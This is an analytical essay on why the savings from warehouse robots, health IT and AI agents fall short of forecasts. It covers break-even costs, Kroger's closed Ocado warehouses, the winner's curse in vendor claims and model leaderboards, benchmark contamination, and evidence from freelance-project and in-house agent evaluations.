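The break-even volume is the fixed cost divided by the saving on each order, or $30 million / ($12 − $4) = 3.75 million orders. The robots work equally well in all three rows, but the whole saving disappears if orders fall 25% short of the plan. A bad forecast does much less harm when workers pick by hand, because a grocer with fewer orders can pay for fewer hours of work.

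The calculation changes once the warehouse is built. Suppose $20 million of the yearly fixed cost is for equipment the grocer has already bought and can't resell, so closing the site would save only the other $10 million. At 2 million orders, staying open then costs $9 an order, which is still cheaper than picking by hand. Even if the warehouse was a bad purchase, the grocer should close it only if orders fall below 1.25 million.

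### Kroger's robotic warehouses

Kroger, the largest American grocer, closed three such warehouses less than five years after the first of them opened. They used technology from Ocado, a British online grocer that also supplies automated warehouses to other retailers. Robots in these warehouses pick and pack customers' orders, and smaller depots called spokes pass some orders on to local delivery vans.

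According to Automated Warehouse's *Kroger to pay Ocado $350M to shut down three sites*, Kroger and Ocado made their agreement in May 2018 and planned 20 warehouses. The first opened near Cincinnati in April 2021. Grocery Dive reported that Kroger paused the programme in September 2023 to see whether the existing sites would meet its performance benchmarks. In March 2024 Kroger announced the closure of three spoke facilities in Florida and Texas that had missed those benchmarks. It still arranged later that year to install newer Ocado equipment, and in early 2025 it still intended to open warehouses in Charlotte and Phoenix.

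By November 2025 Kroger had built eight of the 20 warehouses, and it announced that it would close three of them in January. According to Supply Chain Dive, the Florida warehouse had opened in June 2021, the Wisconsin one in June 2022 and the Maryland one in June 2023, so the newest had run for about two and a half years. Kroger (2025) expected a charge of about $2.6 billion, which it attributed both to the closures and to the whole automated network falling short of financial expectations. The charge therefore probably includes lost value at warehouses that stayed open, so dividing it by three would overstate the loss on each closed site.

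In December Kroger cancelled the Charlotte warehouse and agreed to pay Ocado $350 million. Chain Store Age's *Kroger to pay $350 million to automation partner as it scales back* notes that the $2.6 billion may already include this payment, so adding the two figures could count it twice. Ocado expected to lose about $50 million in yearly fees from the three sites. Kroger was willing to pay about seven years' fees to end the contracts, which makes sense only if they had more than seven years left or the sites were losing money even before the fees.

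Kroger expected the closures and other changes to its online business to add about $400 million to operating profit in 2026. Some of that increase may be an accounting effect. A company that writes down its equipment records less depreciation in later years, which raises reported profit without saving any cash.

Results since then have been fairly good. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kroger Q3 2026* (2026) reported on December 3 that Kroger's online sales had grown 16% in a year and that its online business had become more profitable, but did not say by how much. Online growth was 17% in the same quarter of 2025, so the closures did not noticeably slow it, although the 16% is an adjusted figure and may leave out sales that Kroger lost at the closed sites.

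Kroger has also turned back to ordinary shops. When its chairman, Ron Sargent, announced the payment to Ocado, he said the company had put too little capital into shops because so much had gone into projects such as the warehouses (Bisnow, *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses*). In October 2026, Kroger announced plans for 110 new shops (Wilson, 2026, *Kroger to open 110 stores; unveils three updated formats*).

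### Why the warehouses did not pay

Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive who now advises retailers, told Grocery Dive that Kroger had put the warehouses outside cities, where too few people ordered and the vans had to drive far. Fewer orders raise the fixed cost per order, and longer drives raise the running cost. In the example, if delivery from the warehouse cost $3 more per order than delivery from a nearby shop, the break-even volume would rise from 3.75 million orders to 6 million, more than the grocer had planned for.

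Suzy Davidkhanian, an analyst quoted by The Spokesman-Review, blamed shoppers' quick return to stores at the end of the pandemic. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kroger's online sales had been growing by more than 10% a year for five quarters when it announced the closures. But national growth doesn't guarantee enough orders for a particular warehouse in Wisconsin, and Kroger could serve many online customers from its 2,700 stores. Because it had already paid for those stores, using them for online orders added little fixed cost.

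Customers also wanted their groceries sooner. Kroger had bet that they would accept slower delivery at a reasonable price, while delivery companies such as Instacart and DoorDash were introducing 30-minute services. A warehouse outside the city struggles to deliver as quickly as a shop a mile from the customer. Slow delivery would have reduced orders, so its effect is hard to separate from that of low demand.

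There is less evidence about the machines themselves. Automated Warehouse mentions website outages, late orders and warehouse fires at Ocado, but does not say that any of them affected Kroger. The decision to install newer equipment suggests that the original machines could have been more efficient. But Kroger kept five of the warehouses and ordered more capacity for the one in Detroit, which it probably would not have done if the robots were the main problem. Low demand and long drives are the best-supported causes, but poor machine performance may have contributed.

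The cost of an order can't settle the question, as the example warehouse shows:

| Change from the plan | Cost per order |
| --- | --- |
| None | $10 |
| Orders fall from 5 million to 3 million | $14 |
| Longer drives add $3 | $13 |
| The machines need more staff, which adds $2 | $12 |
| All three changes | $19 |

The warehouse in the last row costs $19 an order, the same as one with short drives and flawless machines but only 2 million orders. To tell them apart, an investigator would need each site's orders per day, miles driven per order and items picked per hour of work. Press reports on Kroger's closures lack these figures.

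### Ocado's busier warehouses

In response to the closures, Ocado's chief executive, Tim Steiner, said the company was still investing heavily in its work for Kroger and that its technology had "evolved significantly". Kroger said it would keep using automated warehouses where demand was denser.

Demand for Ocado's own deliveries in Britain is much denser. Retail Times' *Ocado Retail gains momentum, but investors remain skeptical, says GlobalData* (2026) put Ocado Retail's revenue for the first half of the year at £1.76 billion, up 15.1%, and its orders at 554,000 a week, up 12.8%. That is about 29 million orders a year in a country slightly smaller than Oregon. These figures are good evidence that customers want the service, but they don't show what each order costs.

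Ocado Group's profits are also weak evidence of how well its warehouses ran. It made a pretax profit of £17.1 million from continuing operations in that half-year, after a loss of £173.1 million a year earlier, according to dpa-AFX's *OCADO Reports Pretax Profit From Cont. Ops. In H1; FY26 Guidance Unchanged* (2026). Kroger's payment was due in January, so some of the improvement may have come from closing warehouses rather than running them well.

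Retailers are still buying the system. Ocado and the South Korean retailer Lotte opened their first automated warehouse in August (Peachey, 2026, *Ocado and Lotte launch automated fulfilment centre in South Korea*). A month earlier, Ocado Group (2026) announced a warehouse for a European grocer. The grocer will quickly move its existing online orders there and expects to use just over half of the site's capacity at opening. In the example, a warehouse built for 5 million orders that opened with 2.6 million would cost about $15.50 an order, so it would still need more orders to pay off. But the European grocer already has about half of the orders needed to fill its site and has to forecast only the rest.

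### Paying engineers to run the robots

A factory can also save less than planned because the machines need expensive people to run them. While Tesla was struggling to get the Model 3 robots to work, analysts at Bernstein estimated what the robots would save if they did work. Business Insider reproduced the calculation, which starts from ten hours of labour in the final assembly of a car and assumes that Tesla could automate half of it:

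| Per car | Saving or cost |
| --- | --- |
| Five hours of assembly work at $30 an hour | saves $150 |
| One hour of a robot engineer's time | costs $100 |
| Extra equipment: $4,000 for each car of yearly capacity, spread over seven years | costs $571 |
| Result | loses $521 |

The cost of the engineer cancels out two-thirds of the labour saving. Robert Lutz described a similar problem at GM, where technicians cost more than the workers they displaced. With only $50 a car left in savings, the extra equipment would take 80 years to pay for itself.

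These were rough numbers from analysts who had not seen the line, and the engineer's hour is a guess. But that guess hardly affects their conclusion, because even without the engineer, the robots would save only $150 a car, about a quarter of the extra equipment cost. The result depends far more on the $4,000 figure and on the assumption that Tesla would use all of its capacity. If Tesla made half as many cars, the extra equipment would cost $1,143 per car.

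### What an accepted result costs

An AI agent needs no warehouse, but its price can mislead a buyer in the same way. Developers usually charge companies by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The buyer pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones, and also has to pay somebody to check the results and somebody to connect the agent to the company's systems. A more useful figure is the cost per accepted result:

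cost per accepted result = (AI cost per attempt + review cost per attempt) / share accepted + fixed cost a year / accepted results a year

Suppose an agent drafts replies to billing complaints. Each draft costs $2 in AI usage. An employee who costs $40 an hour spends six minutes checking each draft, which adds $4, and accepts 60% of them. When the employee rejects a draft, the agent tries again. Connecting the agent to the billing system and maintaining the connection cost $60,000 a year, and the company needs 10,000 replies.

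| Situation | Cost per accepted reply |
| --- | --- |
| As described | $16.00 |
| The AI becomes 13 times cheaper | $12.92 |
| The AI becomes free | $12.67 |
| The AI costs the same, but the employee accepts 90% of drafts | $12.67 |
| As described, but the company needs only 5,000 replies | $22.00 |

The company pays eight times the $2 that a single attempt appears to cost. Raising the acceptance rate from 60% to 90% saves as much as getting the AI for free, because the company pays for fewer attempts and fewer reviews.

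The formula underestimates the cost of retries because it assumes that an agent is as likely to succeed after a failure as before it. If an employee instead wrote the rejected 40% of replies by hand, at $20 each for half an hour's work, the average cost across all replies would be $20, the same as without the agent.

### What falling AI prices change

The price of the AI itself is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, reported that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about 13-fold a year. Their research group, Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

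The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also varies between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the "cost-of-pass", the average spending on attempts for each correct answer, fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold a year on another. This measure includes spending on failed attempts but not on having a person check the answers.

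Cheaper AI lowers the cost of every attempt, every retry and any checks by a second model. It helps most where a program can recognise a correct result, because the company can then run many attempts and keep one that passes. It does not directly lower the employee's wages, the cost of connecting the agent to company systems or the damage from mistakes that nobody catches. In the billing example, the first 13-fold fall in the AI's price saves $3.08 a reply, and a second saves only another 24 cents.

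A company also has to change models to get most of the saving. Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that the list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. For a given level of capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), entirely because more capable models came onto the market. Each change of model requires more testing. It can also break a process built around the old model, as some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had learned.

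Zhu's 40% and Epoch's 13-fold can both be right because they measure different things. Epoch tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score, while Zhu estimated how prices changed across the whole range of models on sale. Zhu also measured the price per token, which misses the savings when a model needs fewer tokens for a task. Zhu's data did not establish that the price of a completed task fell. But those data relied on token counts from a single period in the summer of 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest costs in Epoch's data, so they can't be used to test Epoch's estimate.

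Epoch has also tested agents on its own staff's work, where it is easier to see how much effort review takes. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the newer models it tested met the employee standard either.

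Some of the mistakes would take an expert to find. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A reviewer would have to examine the experiment's set-up to notice the error, which takes just as long however little the AI costs. By contrast, Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

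## How sales claims come to be too high

Epoch could test agents on its own staff's work before relying on them. Most buyers have to start from a vendor's figure, which is often too high even when nobody has lied. One reason is that buyers compare several vendors and choose the one with the best figure.

Suppose ten vendors sell systems that would each get 70% of the buyer's cases right. Every vendor tests its system honestly, but the scores contain random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, about what a test of 100 cases would give. The buyer picks the vendor with the highest score.

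The errors average zero across the ten vendors, but not for the winner. All ten would have to score 70% or less for the winner's figure not to be too high, and the chance of that is 0.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or about one in 1,000. The chance that all ten errors are below any given size x follows from the same reasoning:

chance that the best score is less than x points too high = (chance that a single score is less than x points too high)^10

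If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best score is too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, or 7.7 points. The buyer expects nearly 78% and gets 70%, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

| Equally good vendors compared | Average overstatement by the best score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 50 | 11.2 points |

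Larger tests reduce the problem. With 400 cases instead of 100, the random error halves, and so does the overstatement.

Real systems differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If the ten systems' true scores also varied around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best reported score would average about 81% and that system's true score about 75%. The buyer would still be right to choose that system, but should not expect it to score 81% again. A second test of the winner on new cases would remove the bias, because the result of that test played no part in choosing the winner.

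### Trials under good conditions

A vendor can produce a similar effect alone by choosing which trials to advertise. Suppose its software saves an average of 20% of working time at ten pilot sites, with a standard deviation of 10 points between sites. If the vendor advertises only the best three, their average saving will be about 31%. A second test at those three sites might not lower this figure, because the software may suit them better, but the next customer should still expect about 20%.

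Vendors also have legitimate reasons to run early trials at good sites. At a hospital with tidy records and enthusiastic staff, they can see what the software can do before trying it in harder places. But the result misleads buyers if a salesperson presents it as typical.

A vendor's engineers can raise the result further by fixing faults quickly and sometimes by adjusting the system to the cases in the trial. Suppose an AI agent gets 70 of 100 cases right. An engineer studies the 30 failures and rewrites the agent's instructions until it gets 20 of them right. The agent now scores 90% on those 100 cases, but some of the new instructions won't help on the next 100. The buyer needs a score on cases the engineer has not seen, and needs to know how much of the engineer's time the price includes.

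Confidentiality makes inflated sales claims harder to detect. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing performance tests without the vendor's permission, and pilot contracts may keep results private to protect patient data or prices. If a product did well at three of ten sites, a prospective buyer can check those three but may never hear about the other seven.

### RAND's $81 billion

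An estimate can also be too high because readers forget its conditions. In 2005 Richard Hillestad and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, estimated that health information technology could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. Their model extended the effects of electronic records found in earlier studies to the whole country. They expected most of the savings to come from greater efficiency and a smaller part from safer care.

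Hillestad and colleagues assumed that hospitals and doctors would adopt connected systems widely, use them effectively and make "appropriate changes in health care", conditions that Kellermann and Jones (2013) quote in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*. Hillestad and colleagues wrote that their figures described what could happen, not what would.

The effects of these conditions multiply, much like the losses in the automated cell. If each of the four conditions (wide adoption, connected systems, good use and the right changes in practice) held for only 70% of care, independently of the others, all four would hold together for 24%. The saving would then be about $19 billion instead of $81 billion.

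The choice of evidence also favoured a high figure, because Hillestad and colleagues treated studies that found no benefit as probable cases of poor implementation. That is consistent with estimating potential, but it makes the result a poor forecast for ordinary hospitals. The Congressional Budget Office criticised the estimate on these grounds in 2008. The study's sponsors included Cerner and General Electric, which both sold electronic record systems and so had an interest in the result, though this doesn't show that the researchers skewed the analysis.

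According to Kellermann and Jones, the paper became one of the most popular its journal had published and helped to energise federal efforts to promote electronic records. In 2009 Congress agreed to pay hospitals and doctors to adopt such records, a programme that eventually cost tens of billions of dollars.

Kellermann and Jones, who also worked at RAND, reassessed the estimate in 2013. They found quality and efficiency were only marginally better, if at all. About 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals used at least a basic electronic record, and the main products could not exchange information with each other. Health care systems had until then had little incentive to buy or develop products that could. Many products were mainly for documenting care and billing for it, and few were easy for doctors to use. RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013) said providers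 would also have to redesign their work before the savings could appear.

Both accounts mention that yearly health spending had grown by $800 billion since 2005, to $2.8 trillion. This is weak evidence against the estimate, because a saving of $81 billion would be only about 3% of that spending, and growth in other costs could easily have hidden it.

Kellermann and Jones defended their colleagues' analysis and blamed the design and use of the systems for the shortfall. They expected the benefits to arrive once the original conditions were met. This defence is fair to the 2005 paper, which stated its conditions plainly, but it makes the estimate almost impossible to refute, because anyone can blame missing savings on an unmet condition. Buyers and governments need to know how likely the conditions are to be met, and the $81 billion estimate does not account for that.

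### Watson and agreement with doctors

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Two years later, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that it would use Watson in its campaign to end cancer. Watson was meant to synthesise the medical literature, interpret patients' records and recommend treatments for diseases including leukaemia, according to Firstsource's *The benchmark passed. The deployment didn't*.

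Auditors from the University of Texas System, to which MD Anderson belongs, reviewed the hospital's Watson project in 2016. By then the hospital had spent about $62 million on outside firms and had not put the software into regular use. It had also moved to a new electronic record system that Watson did not connect to. The auditors criticised how the hospital had awarded contracts and paid bills, but they gave no opinion on whether the software worked. The audit is therefore good evidence that the purchase was badly managed, but weak evidence about the quality of Watson's advice.

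Watson for Oncology was a separate product, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. Much of the published evidence for it came from studies of how often it agreed with doctors. In the best-known study, at the Manipal cancer centre in Bangalore, it agreed with the hospital's specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases.

Two choices helped to produce that figure. The researchers counted agreement if the software listed the doctors' treatment as either "recommended" or "for consideration", so the software could agree without putting that treatment first. The specialists also reviewed the cases where they had disagreed with the software, without seeing its advice. They had a good reason, since new treatments had appeared after their first decision. But reviewing only the disagreements can raise the agreement rate and can't lower it. Some of the original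 agreements might also have changed on review.

Studies of other cancers and in other countries often found much lower agreement. Even perfect agreement would have been a weak selling point, because software that always agrees with a hospital's specialists doesn't change any treatment there. It could still help a hospital without specialists, but to show that, IBM would have needed to compare patients' outcomes with and without the software.

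### Why buyers believe high figures

Buyers can create a winner's curse inside their own companies. Suppose managers propose many projects that would each really return 10% a year. Their estimates are honest, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the board approves only projects with an estimated return above 15%. About one proposal in six passes. The approved projects have an average estimate of 17.6% but return 10%. The board meant its strict standard to keep out bad investments, but the only projects that meet it are those whose returns were overestimated by more than 5 points, so every approved project will disappoint.

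Managers also learn what figure a proposal needs to get approved. A manager who wants a robot and knows the board expects it to pay for itself within three years has little reason to question a vendor who says it will take two and a half. If it takes seven, the manager may have moved to another job by then. Vendors are also under pressure to exaggerate, because one that honestly promises a 20% saving may lose the contract to one that promises 30%.

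Some buyers have reasons to buy besides saving money. GM wanted to catch up with Toyota, and Denver's aviation director wanted one baggage system for the whole airport. A hospital that received federal money for adopting electronic records might reasonably have bought them without expecting to save anything. In such cases the buyer may use the optimistic forecast mainly to justify a decision already made.

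AI purchases follow a similar course. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of trials in software engineering and medicine, reports that vendors routinely promise large savings and that organisations commit substantial money before there is good evidence from real use.

### The best of 27 models

AI developers often have many versions of a model to choose from, so a winner's curse can arise before any buyer is involved. Much of the debate concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. Its operators turn the votes into a score for each model and publish a ranking.

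*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and found that some developers had tested several versions privately and published only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 from 20. LMArena, the company that ran the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Like LMArena, the researchers had an interest in the answer, since several of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

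Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from that noise. With margins of about 20 points, the best of 27 identical versions would on average score about 20 points too high. On LMArena's Elo scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%. Few users would notice that difference, but it is enough to overtake several models in a crowded ranking.

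New votes gradually correct for this kind of luck. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers may still test several versions privately, but a released model's score counts as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after release. New votes will not remove an advantage that comes from a version's real appeal to the site's visitors, and that appeal may not benefit a company that wants an agent to process invoices.

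A developer can also use different versions of a model for different tests. If one version scores 80% on coding and 60% on writing, and another scores the reverse, the developer can accurately report 80% on both, but a customer who uses either version gets 80% on one and 60% on the other. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" in this way.

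Private testing inflates scores less when the versions tested are similar, because they tend to get the same questions right by luck. In an example from Yang and Chen's *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even if nobody had tested any versions privately. The models may still differ in quality, but the test had too few questions to show it. A buyer therefore has little reason to pay more for a model just because it ranks one place higher.

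### When models have seen the questions

Because developers train models on huge amounts of public text, contamination can raise a test score without anyone intending it to. If a model could solve 60% of a test's tasks without having seen the answers, and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them, it will score 68%.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some of the benchmark's tasks or solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recalled the task description and the exact code fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

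*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tried to measure how much models remembered of the benchmark. Each model saw a task's ID and small parts of its description, but none of the software. The researchers found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks for every model, and on more than 18%, the models recalled details of the actual solution or its tests. The lower figure is more worrying because the higher one includes weaker evidence, such as naming the right file, which a capable model could sometimes guess.

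Contamination has also changed rankings. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which developers have trained on general text but not yet taught to follow instructions. After answering a test question, some of them wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. The researchers recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

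| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions counted as wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. But the second column understates ability, because it counts every leaked question as wrong and a model might have solved some of them anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 80% of the questions leaked and ERNIE's score fell from 91% to 17%. Those 17 points came from the other 20% of questions, so ERNIE got about 86% of those right. Leakage may have added only about five points to its original score, or more if ERNIE had also seen questions that it did not write out.

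The same researchers looked for signs of a similar problem in finished agents. When they slightly changed 89 coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 84% to 68%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 76% to 63%. The changed tasks may have been somewhat harder, so this alone doesn't prove that the agents had learned the originals. A music task gave more direct evidence, because Kimi K3.1 Pro stated all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, even though the instructions did not specify them.

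Some benchmarks have this problem less than others. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' code with the original solutions on a newer set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had similarity scores between 0.08 and 0.16, where 1 means identical, so they had evidently not copied the solutions word for word, though they could have remembered the general approach. Two of the four base models in the table also lost less than two points, which shows that a model can score well without much detectable leakage.

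### Where the "37% gap" came from

Exaggerated figures also circulate about how badly AI agents perform. Many companies say that agents do 37% worse in real use than on benchmarks. Prefactor's *From Lab to Liability* credits the figure to a 2026 analysis by Kili Technology, which credits it to unnamed research. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* calls it the central finding of a November 2025 paper that used data from agents deployed at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business.

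*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposes a framework called CLEAR, which stands for cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. Mehta tested six agents on 300 business tasks, such as answering customers and checking compliance with rules. Fifteen people who lead AI projects at companies then rated how ready the agents were for use. Their ratings correlated more strongly with the combined CLEAR score (0.83) than with the success rate alone (0.41).

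Mehta did not follow any agent into real use, so the study could not have found a gap between benchmarks and deployment. Mehta writes in the abstract that CLEAR predicts "production success", but the study correlated it only with the experts' opinions. Mehta takes the 37% figure from an AWS report and misnames its authors.

The report, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), compared a team of agents with a single agent on 90 invented scenarios, 30 each in travel, mortgages and software. One language model played the customer, another simulated the tools and a third judged the results. In the software scenarios, the team succeeded in 90% and the single agent in 53%, a difference of 37 percentage points, which is almost certainly where the figure came from.

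The 37-point difference is between two ways of building an agent, both tested in the same simulation. It was the largest of three results, as the difference was 30 points for travel and only 10 for mortgages. With 30 scenarios in each group, the margin of error on the 37-point figure is about 21 points.

Prefactor sells software for monitoring agents, and a large gap makes monitoring seem more necessary, just as a high benchmark score makes a model seem more useful. The company may well have repeated the figure in good faith. But neither Mehta nor Shu and colleagues measured how agents perform after deployment, so we can't tell from their work whether the real gap is larger or smaller than 37%.

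## How well agent benchmarks have tracked deployed results

There seems to be no broad study of how well agent benchmarks predict deployed results. Such a study would need two figures for each of many agents: its benchmark score and its later performance on ordinary work. Researchers could then calculate the benchmark's predictive validity, meaning how closely its scores match later results. A company usually deploys only one or two agents and rarely publishes what happened. By the time it has a year of results, the developer has normally replaced the model.

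METR (2025) found that an agent passed the automated tests on 38% of its coding tasks, but none of the changes that reviewers examined was ready to merge. Other researchers have tried to forecast a narrower result, how often a new model will misbehave in conversation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes that developers state this forecast, then compare it with what users encounter. Forecasting is hardest for agents that use tools, because simulating their deployment may require recreating files and accounts that change as the agents work.

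Neither study shows how well a benchmark predicts useful work. The best evidence on that comes from a benchmark of jobs people were once paid to do, and from a developer's figures on its own staff.

### 240 freelance projects

To build the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online job market, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They discarded unsuitable samples and added some from elsewhere, ending up with 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

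An agent receives the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's. This rate comes close to measuring delivered performance, since it counts only work that a client could use.

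Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that its evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because nearly all of the early work was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree on about 95% of them. The same agreement rate would be stronger evidence now that agents pass more often.

| Best agent | Date | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
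| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Late 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |

Early reports, such as Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that American export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. The later score, about 15.8% of all 240 projects, implies that Fable 5 passed 35 of the first 218 and three of the remaining 22.

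On Scale Labs' current leaderboard, Opus 5.5 is one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra and eight ahead of Fable 5.1. With 240 projects, the margin of error on each score is about five percentage points, so chance could explain the order of the top three, but not the rise from six projects to 51.

Part of that rise came from better testing conditions. Agents in the first evaluations had an hour and up to $30 per project. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and $50 ($150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second agent also criticised each piece of work so the first could revise it. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 6.3% and 8.3% in the same round, so most of Fable 5's lead probably came from the model itself.

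The automation rate doesn't account for money spent on failed projects. If Fable 5 had used the full $150 limit on every project, the AI cost per accepted project would have been about $950, compared with the average of $633 that freelancers charged. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished below the limit. A client could also save money by giving the agent only the kinds of work it does well, which in the early evaluations were mostly audio editing, image generation, report writing and finding data.

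Scores on other benchmarks would have predicted these results poorly. Fable 5.1 solved 99% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a coding benchmark, but matched the professional on only 18% of the freelance projects. Both scores may be accurate, since the work is so different, but a buyer who sees the 99% may wrongly assume that the agent is nearly perfect at work in general.

### Projects are simpler than jobs

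Even a perfect score on the freelance projects would not show that an agent could replace an employee, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. In this review for Epoch AI, they compared the Remote Labor Index with two other benchmarks that aim to measure valuable work:

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Mostly multimedia | Banking, consulting, law | 44 occupations |
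| Origin of tasks | Past freelance jobs | Written by experts | Written by experts |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents each give the agent one set of instructions and accept one result. The agent doesn't have to find out what the client really wants or respond to comments on a draft. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval also supply only the information the task requires, whereas an employee has to find the right files among hundreds and remember the company's policies and what a colleague decided last month. APEX-Agents includes irrelevant files and half-finished projects, though Brand and Burnham could not say how realistic this clutter is.

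They expected agents that scored higher on these benchmarks to be more useful, but mainly in isolated tasks. They also expected workers to spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers who use coding agents already do.

This argument rests on reading the tasks, not on measuring what happened when companies used the agents. It is more convincing for office jobs than for freelancing, where, as Brand and Burnham note, projects naturally come with less background. The lack of conversation can also make a task harder, because the agent has no client to correct it if it misunderstands the brief, whereas a freelancer can usually fix the work after the client complains.

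Benchmark results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals on 71% of GDPval's tasks and on 2.5% of the freelance projects, although the two evaluations used different settings. Someone who had read only one result could have argued, depending on which, that AI was about to replace most office workers or that it was almost useless.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

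A developer can avoid guessing which tasks are realistic by recording what its employees actually ask agents to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, does this for the company's own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed these shares of tasks without human help:

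| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. On one coding benchmark, the leading agents score 99%. The agents and tasks were different, so the 74-point difference does not measure the deployment gap, but it shows that a general coding score can be a poor guide to how well agents will perform on one team's code.

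Records of deployed agents include the vague instructions, unfinished software and company-specific systems that benchmark builders usually remove. They also show how results depend on the user. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent and found that the agent did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. OpenAI's researchers are among the most expert users, so other companies probably won't get the same results from the same agent.

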